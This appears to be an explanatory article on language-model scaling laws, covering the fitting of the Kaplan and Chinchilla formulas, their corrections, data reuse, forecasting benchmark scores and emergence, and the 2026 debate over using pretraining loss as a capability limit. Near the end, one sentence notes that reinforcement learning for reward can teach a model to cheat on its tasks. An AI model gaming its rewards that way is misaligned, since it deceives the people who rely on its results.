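# Scaling laws for text and for physical-world data, and what they mean for AI forecasts

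## What a scaling law is and how it is fitted to text

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers train a family of small models, measure the error of each, and fit a curve to the measurements. They then extend the curve to predict the error of models at sizes nobody has built yet. Such curves exist for many kinds of data, but those for text were the first precise enough to use for planning. Before committing months of a data centre's time to one training run, a laboratory could use much smaller runs to estimate the model's final error and how large the model should be.

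Forecasts of AI rely heavily on the record of language models, but it is unclear whether scaling curves deserve the same trust when the data come from robots, sensors and laboratories. Text has the advantage that people had written an enormous amount of it before anyone wanted to train on it, whereas someone has to record a robot arm folding shirts. Any comparison has to start with how researchers fit the text curves and how many of their own choices go into them.

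### Loss, compute and the exponent

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average of these scores over a whole test text is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. The loss that matters is the one measured on text held back from training. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about one in seven.

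The model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is its size. D stands for the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the training takes, and a short argument in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ties the three together. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and

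$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, later counted the operations in more detail for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found the shortcut accurate to within about 10%.

Loss falls with compute approximately as a power law. In its general form,

$$L = E + \frac{k}{C^{\gamma}}.$$

E is the irreducible loss, the part that, according to the fit, no amount of scale removes. Some of it is a property of language, since nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will end. The rest of the loss is reducible, and the exponent γ sets how fast it shrinks. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, a cut of 11%. With an exponent of 0.15, the cut is 29%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute at 0.15 and about a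 million times at 0.05, so a small difference in the fitted exponent can determine whether a plan is affordable.

"Predictable" is a slippery word for such a curve, because it covers four separate claims:

- Fit: the curve passes close to the runs that researchers have already made.
- Extrapolation: it also passes close to larger runs that come afterwards.
- Skill: a lower loss brings better performance on tasks that people care about.
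- Supply: the data that a larger run needs will exist by the time of the run.

Even a scaling law that fits its data almost perfectly may not extrapolate accurately or predict a model's skill at a task. For text, extrapolation has a good though imperfect record. Loss predicts skill less reliably, and how well it does so varies with the task.

### From a grid of small runs to a formula

Most later work copies the procedure that Hoffmann's team used at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They began by training more than 400 transformers, the standard design for language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

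Hoffmann and colleagues next looked for the best model size at each level of compute. They fixed nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each one. Since C is roughly 6ND, a larger model at the same budget sees fewer tokens. The final loss is therefore lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lack the capacity to fit the data well and larger ones see too few tokens. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its minimum as the best size. On logarithmic axes the nine minima lay close to a straight line, with the best size growing as $C^{0.49}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.51}$. A second method used the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, at any point in its training, and gave an exponent of 0.50 for both.

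They then fitted one formula to all the final losses at once:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is again the irreducible loss. The term with N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with D is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of tokens. An optimizer searched for the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses, under a scoring rule that gives little weight to outliers, and repeated the search from a grid of starting points so as not to settle on a poor local solution. The published result was

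$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

A formula for loss in terms of N and D also determines the compute-optimal split, the division of a compute budget between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. Minimising loss with 6ND held constant gives $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, the point where 1 per cent more parameters reduces loss as much as 1 per cent more tokens. The best model size therefore grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which is about $C^{0.46}$ with these constants, slightly below the results from the other two methods.

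Hoffmann's team then tested the three methods by extrapolating to the compute used to train Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. That compute, about $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, is some 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. The methods put the best model size for it between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly everything they measured. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

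The result was impressive, but the test was fairly coarse. It compared two recipes at one compute budget, and testing the fitted loss would have required runs at several. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer than Gopher and a slightly different tokenizer, so the models differed in more than the split between size and data. Still, the margin was wide enough that few people doubted that training a smaller model on more data was an improvement.

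For Chinchilla, the published formula gives a loss of 1.94, the sum of a size penalty, a data penalty and a floor of 1.69. With N = 70 billion, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083. With D = 1.4 trillion, the data penalty is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. The same arithmetic gives 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of about 0.05. According to the formula, further scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most about 0.25.

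A scaling exponent means little unless the reader also knows what floor the fit assumed. Kaplan and colleagues modelled the entire loss as a power law in compute, with no irreducible term and an exponent of 0.050. The Chinchilla constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 at the best split of compute between model size and data, but it applies only to the loss above the floor. Ten times the compute cuts the whole loss by 11% under the first formula. Under the second, it cuts a remainder of 0.25 by about 30%, a reduction of less than 4% in the whole loss, so the formula with the steeper exponent gives the smaller improvement. The assumed floor therefore matters a good deal when comparing exponents for text with those for video or robot actions.

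### Why two careful teams disagreed

The 2020 paper had reached a different conclusion about how to divide a compute budget, and the industry followed it for two years. Its experiments covered models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss closely followed power laws. It fell with model size at an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters reduced it by 5%, and with dataset size at an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48.

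Kaplan and colleagues concluded from these fits that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the budget, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and train on about 1.8 times the data. Developers roughly followed this rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and a joint Microsoft and Nvidia model 530 billion, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should instead grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for a tenfold budget. If the budget grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 155 times larger and Hoffmann's makes it about 32 times larger.

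Hoffmann's team tested the two rules at $10^{21}$ FLOPs, where the older one implied 4.7 billion parameters and theirs 2.9 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. They attributed the difference between the rules to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and which trainers normally lower towards the end of a run. The 2020 runs all followed one schedule that ended at about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point.

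In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song instead traced much of the gap to how the earlier team counted parameters, combined with the small size of its models. A language model has a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out of N because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a tiny share of a large model but can be most of a small one. A transformer with 4 layers, a width of 512 and the 2020 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 13 million parameters without the table and 38 million with it. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion without it and 1.55 billion with it. From the smaller model to the larger, size grows 117-fold if the table is excluded and 41-fold if it is included. Excluding the table therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with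 compute than it does.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) first reproduced the Kaplan team's result, then removed its causes one at a time. With the 2020 batch size and learning-rate schedule, and with the model's final layer left out of the parameter count, the size exponent came out close to 0.88. Kaplan's team had found the same value before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. The first cause was omitting the compute used by the final layer. The second was the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the 2020 setup, which was too long for small models, since Hoffmann's rule would train a model of 50 million parameters on only about a billion tokens in total. The third was using the same optimizer settings at every scale. Correcting all three brought the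 result into agreement with Hoffmann's. The decay of the learning rate, which Hoffmann's team had suspected, turned out not to be essential.

The dispute therefore came from bookkeeping and from training settings that most harmed the smallest models, where the extrapolation began, and had little to do with language. Both teams' results closely followed straight lines, so a reader could not have told from the quality of the 2020 fit that its advice on model size was off by a factor of several at the scales people cared about.

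Kaplan and colleagues did warn in the 2020 paper that two of their laws eventually contradict each other. With enough compute, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the few tokens that the recommended training would use. They estimated that this happens at about 10,000 petaflop-days, or $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and wrote that the laws must fail at or before that point. Gopher's training compute came close to that level less than two years after the paper.

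### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

The newer law needed repairs as well. The third of Hoffmann's methods, the formula, never quite matched the other two, and it came with suspiciously narrow error bars. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt the data from a published chart, recovering each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They got 245 runs this way, set aside five outliers with very little data for their size, and fitted the same formula again:

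$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085.4}{D^{0.366}}.$$

The original constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons. First, the paper rounded the exponent on data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the original team confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimizer stop before it reached the best answer. This second mistake also explains the paper's narrow error bars. The paper gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

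For Chinchilla itself the two versions compare like this:

| Part of the loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Formula as published in 2022 | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 2%, but the reducible part differs by more than a third. Fits like these estimate the loss near the runs they are based on far better than they estimate the floor, because a higher floor and a steeper exponent produce almost the same curve over the measured range. The corrected constants are also imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293 on the estimate of 2,085. Claims about how much room for improvement is left in a type of data depend on the floor, E, which is the hardest number to estimate from runs with losses well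 above it.

The correction brought the formula's practical advice into line with the rest of the evidence. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected formula predicts the lowest loss at about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what the team had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the formula and found that the advice holds even with sizeable errors in the parameter counts.

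Twenty tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, and people often apply it too widely. It minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to serve.

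How far the formula extrapolates is a separate question from whether the 2022 constants were right. Hoffmann's team had already seen that the line of best model sizes bends slightly, because fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs gave different answers. The bend suggested that very large budgets call for smaller models than the straight line predicts. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on existing collections of training runs. On the Farseer collection, the Chinchilla form accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error is about three times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs inside it. The paper's own formula halves the error inside the range but does barely better far outside it. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, however, the Chinchilla form's error far outside the range rose to six times that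 of the paper's formula. The design of the small runs can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula. Different models can also account for the same observations about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this problem for scaling laws.

### Running short of fresh text

All of this assumes new data at every step. With few exceptions, the models used to fit the Chinchilla law were trained on less than one full pass through their data. Chinchilla itself went through its web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but through only 13% of the available code. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore claimed only that their results should hold on other datasets as long as training does not go through the data more than once.

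"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" projects that, under this rule, a compute-optimal model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.7 trillion tokens of text, one with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. At some point a developer has to reuse text, so it matters how much a model gains from training on the same text a second or a tenth time.

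Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with some 400 training runs on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to about four passes over the same text, the loss was almost as low as with the same quantity of fresh text. Beyond that the returns fell away, and in the end further passes added nothing. They captured the pattern by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens,

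$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right],$$

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* came out at about 15. Four passes are worth about 3.7 fresh ones. Forty are worth about 15, and even an unlimited number would not be worth much more than 16. By this formula the trillion-parameter model above could make do with nearly 6 trillion distinct tokens, each read four times, in place of 21 trillion read once. Those are useful savings for anyone with a shortage of a few times over. They do little for a field whose data fall short by a factor of a thousand.

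### What the curve holds fixed

Every constant in these formulas is specific to one architecture, optimizer, tokenizer, test set, and way of choosing and cleaning the text. Changing these choices shifts the curve, sometimes by a large amount. The 2020 paper notes that its own scale constants depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much better data and better model designs each contributed to progress from 2019 to 2025. They took published model designs and public text collections representative of each year, and trained combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. At that budget, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Losses could not be meaningfully compared because the training data differed between runs, so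 they scored the models on fairly easy benchmarks and accepted the extra noise. The experiment was small, at less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, but in it the largest improvement came from data quality, which a standard scaling law treats as constant. Data quality can also change the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text.

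Small runs can also be misleading about new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations help little or even do slight harm at low compute, but help more and more as compute grows. A team that screens ideas on small models may discard such a method, and a curve fitted before the method was adopted will underestimate how well a large run that uses it performs.

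In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict recorded data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-back sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

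A single scaling law cannot produce that shape if compute grows steadily. When compute rises by the same factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage, so the absolute drop gets smaller each year. To make the line seven times steeper on a fixed curve, the yearly growth factor of compute would have to rise to its seventh power. A developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow about 16,000-fold a year. A developer whose compute had been growing only 1.5-fold a year would need about 17-fold growth, which might be possible.

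The LessWrong commenter gw proposes something close to this second possibility in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In gw's view, the slow years were the anomaly. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had a backlog of unused computing power to spend on several larger runs in succession. The record fits this account reasonably well. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The blog also reports two doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The held-back sample is also small, so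 there is some chance that the bend in the curve is an artefact.

gw, too, attributes part of the drop to a change of methods, since two years of research went into the new models. How much of the drop came from methods and how much from added compute is unsettled. Anthropic has released its own loss curve, which also slopes downward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), first author on the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Both companies plotted loss against time. Raschka asked for OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would be the most helpful version here. If all 13 models lay on one curve, the improvement would have come from compute.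 If the 2026 models lay below the curve through the earlier ones, the training recipe would have changed, and the old law would not have predicted the new models' loss.

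## From lower prediction error to useful skill in language models

A model with lower loss on held-out code predicts code better, but it does not necessarily fix more bugs or answer more chemistry questions correctly. Developers usually want to forecast these skills, which requires a second law that links loss to task performance. This second law has a much less consistent record than the law that predicts loss.

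### Predicting a score in two steps

Researchers usually start with the familiar curve from compute to loss, fitted to a family of small models. They then plot each model's loss against its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and fit another curve through those points. For a larger model, they read the expected loss off the first curve and use the second to convert it into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the common form of the conversion:

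$$\text{score} \approx a\,\sigma\big(b(L-l_0)\big)+c.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The constant c is the score from guessing, a is how far the curve rises above c, l₀ is the loss at the midpoint of that rise, and b sets the steepness. L is the loss on the benchmark's own questions, so each benchmark needs its own curve.

Suppose that guessing earns 25%, the score can rise 70 points above that, b is −20 and l₀ is 0.8. Lowering the loss from 1.1 to 1.0 raises the score from 25.2% to 26.3%. Further cuts of 0.1 raise it to 33%, then 60%, then 87%. On a test of 100 questions, luck moves a score of 25% by about four points either way. A researcher who had only the first two models could not distinguish the gain from luck or tell at what loss the score would start to climb. Even with more data points, according to *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the fit is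 sensitive to the optimizer's settings and starting values.

A model can also have lower loss than another on a single question and still score worse, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, not on whether a wrong answer is more probable. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct one a 30% probability and splits the rest evenly among the others gets the question right. A model that gives the correct option 40% and a wrong option 45% has lower loss but gets the question wrong.

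Forecasts of this general kind have nevertheless worked. The best-known example is GPT-4, for which OpenAI registered a prediction before training ended. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes the test, which used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises graded by running the code. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. It helped that OpenAI fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, which changes smoothly even while the pass rate is tiny. Extrapolation failed on a reasoning task in the same report, where models had been getting worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

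OpenAI's forecast went directly from compute to score, but for Llama 3 in 2024, Meta used the two-step version. It predicted from runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs how a model with 405 billion parameters, trained with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, would score on a set of school science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low. The second step was easier because Meta could also use its older Llama 2 models, which already scored well above the small runs.

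Forecasters without access to a developer's losses can use another intermediate measure to predict benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for predicting how well AI agents perform. One method used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. It forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best published result at that point was about 81%. The forecast was fairly close, but the method extends a historical trend and doesn't estimate how much extra compute would improve performance.

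### Sudden jumps in ability

The flat stretch at the bottom of the S-curve led to a long dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ FLOPs and then rose quickly. That much compute is about three times the largest budget in the grid of runs behind the Chinchilla law, so a forecaster with a similar grid would have seen no sign of the rise.

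Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer, exact-match scoring marks the whole answer wrong when one digit is wrong, so a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores $p^5$. As p rises steadily from 50% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 77%, with most of the gain near the end. Quanta Magazine recounts that when the team gave partial credit for addition, the models improved gradually. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, the team found that over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

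The paper gives two lesser causes, quoted in The Decoder. Tests with few questions cannot detect a small model's rare successes, so the model appears to have no ability. Researchers had also tested few large models, which left gaps in the curves where the scores were rising.

The arithmetic of exact-match scoring carries over to long tasks, where partial credit is often worth little. If a task has thirty steps and every one must succeed, then

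$$0.90^{30} \approx 0.04 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

An agent that is 90% reliable at each step finishes 4% of 30-step tasks, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 74%. An agent needs 97.7% reliability per step to have a 50% chance of finishing. The first agent has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, and the second about 69. This is one reason time horizons can grow quickly while loss changes little.

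The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that mistakes can't be corrected, but real agents can often correct theirs. If an agent notices every failed step and gets one more try at it, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% per step and from 4% to 74% on the whole task, with no improvement in the underlying model. Correlated errors also change the result, since an agent that misunderstands the task at the start may fail at every later step.

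The two ways of scoring can give very different results on the same benchmark. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the best agents on SWE-CoWork, a recent coding benchmark, passed nearly two-thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. A forecaster would prefer the share of tests passed, because it is likely to change smoothly, while a customer who needs the whole job done would want the number of tasks solved. Schaeffer's explanation makes many jumps easier to forecast if someone has found the underlying quantity that changes smoothly, but the customer still experiences a jump.

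Some discontinuities also remain after researchers change the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes experiments in which researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Some runs learn the skill and others do not, so the results fall into two clusters. The share of successful runs rises gradually with scale, but a developer who can afford only one large run still sees a jump, and when it appears depends partly on luck.

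Abrupt changes also occur during training. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) discusses a network that learns modular division, a kind of clock arithmetic. The network masters its training examples early, but its accuracy on new ones climbs steeply from chance to perfect only much later. This effect, called grokking, is real, but it comes from a small artificial problem and concerns training time, so it is weak evidence about what happens when language models get bigger.

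*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, proposes a stricter standard. A claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists under other metrics, other prompts and separate subsets of the questions, and if researchers can identify a different kind of mechanism in large models than in small ones. Checking subsets separately matters because averaging over easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold even when each group improves smoothly. Few of the jumps reported in 2022 came with evidence on all these points.

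### How often loss predicts the score

The emergence dispute was about striking cases, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common irregular behaviour is on ordinary benchmarks. They reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and plotted each score against loss. They counted a task as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. The other 28 fell into five groups: scores that got worse as loss fell, scores that changed direction, very noisy trends, no trend at all, and a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

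The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Some of the models had trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, both groups lay on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored far higher at any given loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so these models predicted code badly but were no worse at everyday English. On another task, answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which training set appeared better.

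Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that Gadre's team shared with a second project, using 200 saved models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On a test of common-sense questions, scores followed a smooth curve in one project but rose and fell in the other. The projects had used different prompts and different numbers of answer choices. On a yes-or-no reading test, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

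The 39% figure comes from one collection of fairly small models, so it doesn't estimate how predictable benchmarks are in general. Some of the tasks on which performance stayed flat may have been too hard for a model with 7 billion parameters. That explanation doesn't help forecasters, who have only the smaller models to work with. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurement might solve much of the problem, as better training methods did for neural networks.

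Work from 2026 suggests that loss can track capability under some conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the mixed results and points to a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which loss corresponded to capability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when the architecture or tokenizer changed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar regularity in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases of it. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve relating loss to score.

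These findings can be reconciled with Lourie's. If all models lie on one curve relating loss to score, two models with the same loss will have about the same score, which lets a developer compare training recipes with little compute. But the curve can be flat over the whole measured range and steep just beyond it, so a relation that fits the measured models well can still extrapolate badly.

The link from compute through pretraining loss to benchmark score has also held in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) studied 141 pretrained models of particle collisions, five of them held out of the fit. After further training on two benchmark tasks, models with lower pretraining loss were better at filtering out uninteresting collisions. According to the paper, this result is limited to its own model family, compute range and benchmarks, and is not evidence that loss predicts performance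 on arbitrary new physics questions.

Several groups now think a single average loss is too crude a measure. An average can stay the same while a model gets better at arithmetic and worse at recalling names. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network to predict later scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that an accurate conversion from loss to benchmark score needed more than 200 separate validation sets. The data points for such a fit are easy to collect, however, because every checkpoint saved during a single training run supplies one. *Item Response Scaling Laws* drops the two-step fit and borrows a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability along with each question's difficulty.

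Benchmarks still limit what these studies can show. A controlled study can show that scores follow loss for a fixed list of questions and a fixed recipe, over the range it covers, but not what happens on skills that nobody has written questions for. The questions in most of these studies are also fairly easy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier scaling studies had not tested their methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, the kind of reasoning that interests forecasters most.

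*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can also shift scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. The paper therefore estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, not the average score. It also cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on models trained on the kind of task in the test. Such training can make scores look more predictable, but it mixes up the effect of scale with that of a model's release date.

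### Loss as a yardstick of capability

The current argument between OpenAI and Anthropic centres on post-training. Pachocki regards pretraining as building a very good compressor of data, and most other techniques as ways to use the resulting intelligence. Benchmarks become less useful as models reach the top scores, whereas loss on a fixed sample has been the same measure for years. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models.

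According to Cornelißen, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's sample of its own code, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki associates the first level with fluent conversation, the second with useful step-by-step reasoning, and the third with solutions to long-open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further important abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The objection is fair, because people matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and three levels are too few to fit a curve anyway.

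Kaplan answered with data on models whose loss hardly changed while their abilities did. The capability index in the comparison is Anthropic's version of a measure that combines many benchmarks into one number. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out the contrast between GPT-4o and o3, and the Chinese technology blogger 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives more of the figures:

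| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Much of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which taught the later models to reason at length before answering. The index also rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at almost constant loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was clearly more capable.

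The same table partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one of the two with the lower loss scores higher. This agrees with the small-scale studies, in which loss was informative when the rest of the recipe stayed fixed. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering loss, so the two scientists disagree more about whether loss can serve as a limit than about the facts. According to Lorica, Kaplan adds that developers held back by such a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models, and that the limit would push them to get more out of reinforcement learning. The second effect would be unfortunate, because training for reward can teach a model to cheat on its tasks.

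In 2026 the mismatch reversed, as OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster while broad capability indices showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Increases in that gain could have kept the indices rising while loss was nearly flat, with pretraining taking over later as a source of improvement. This would fit a finding by the research group Epoch AI that its index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

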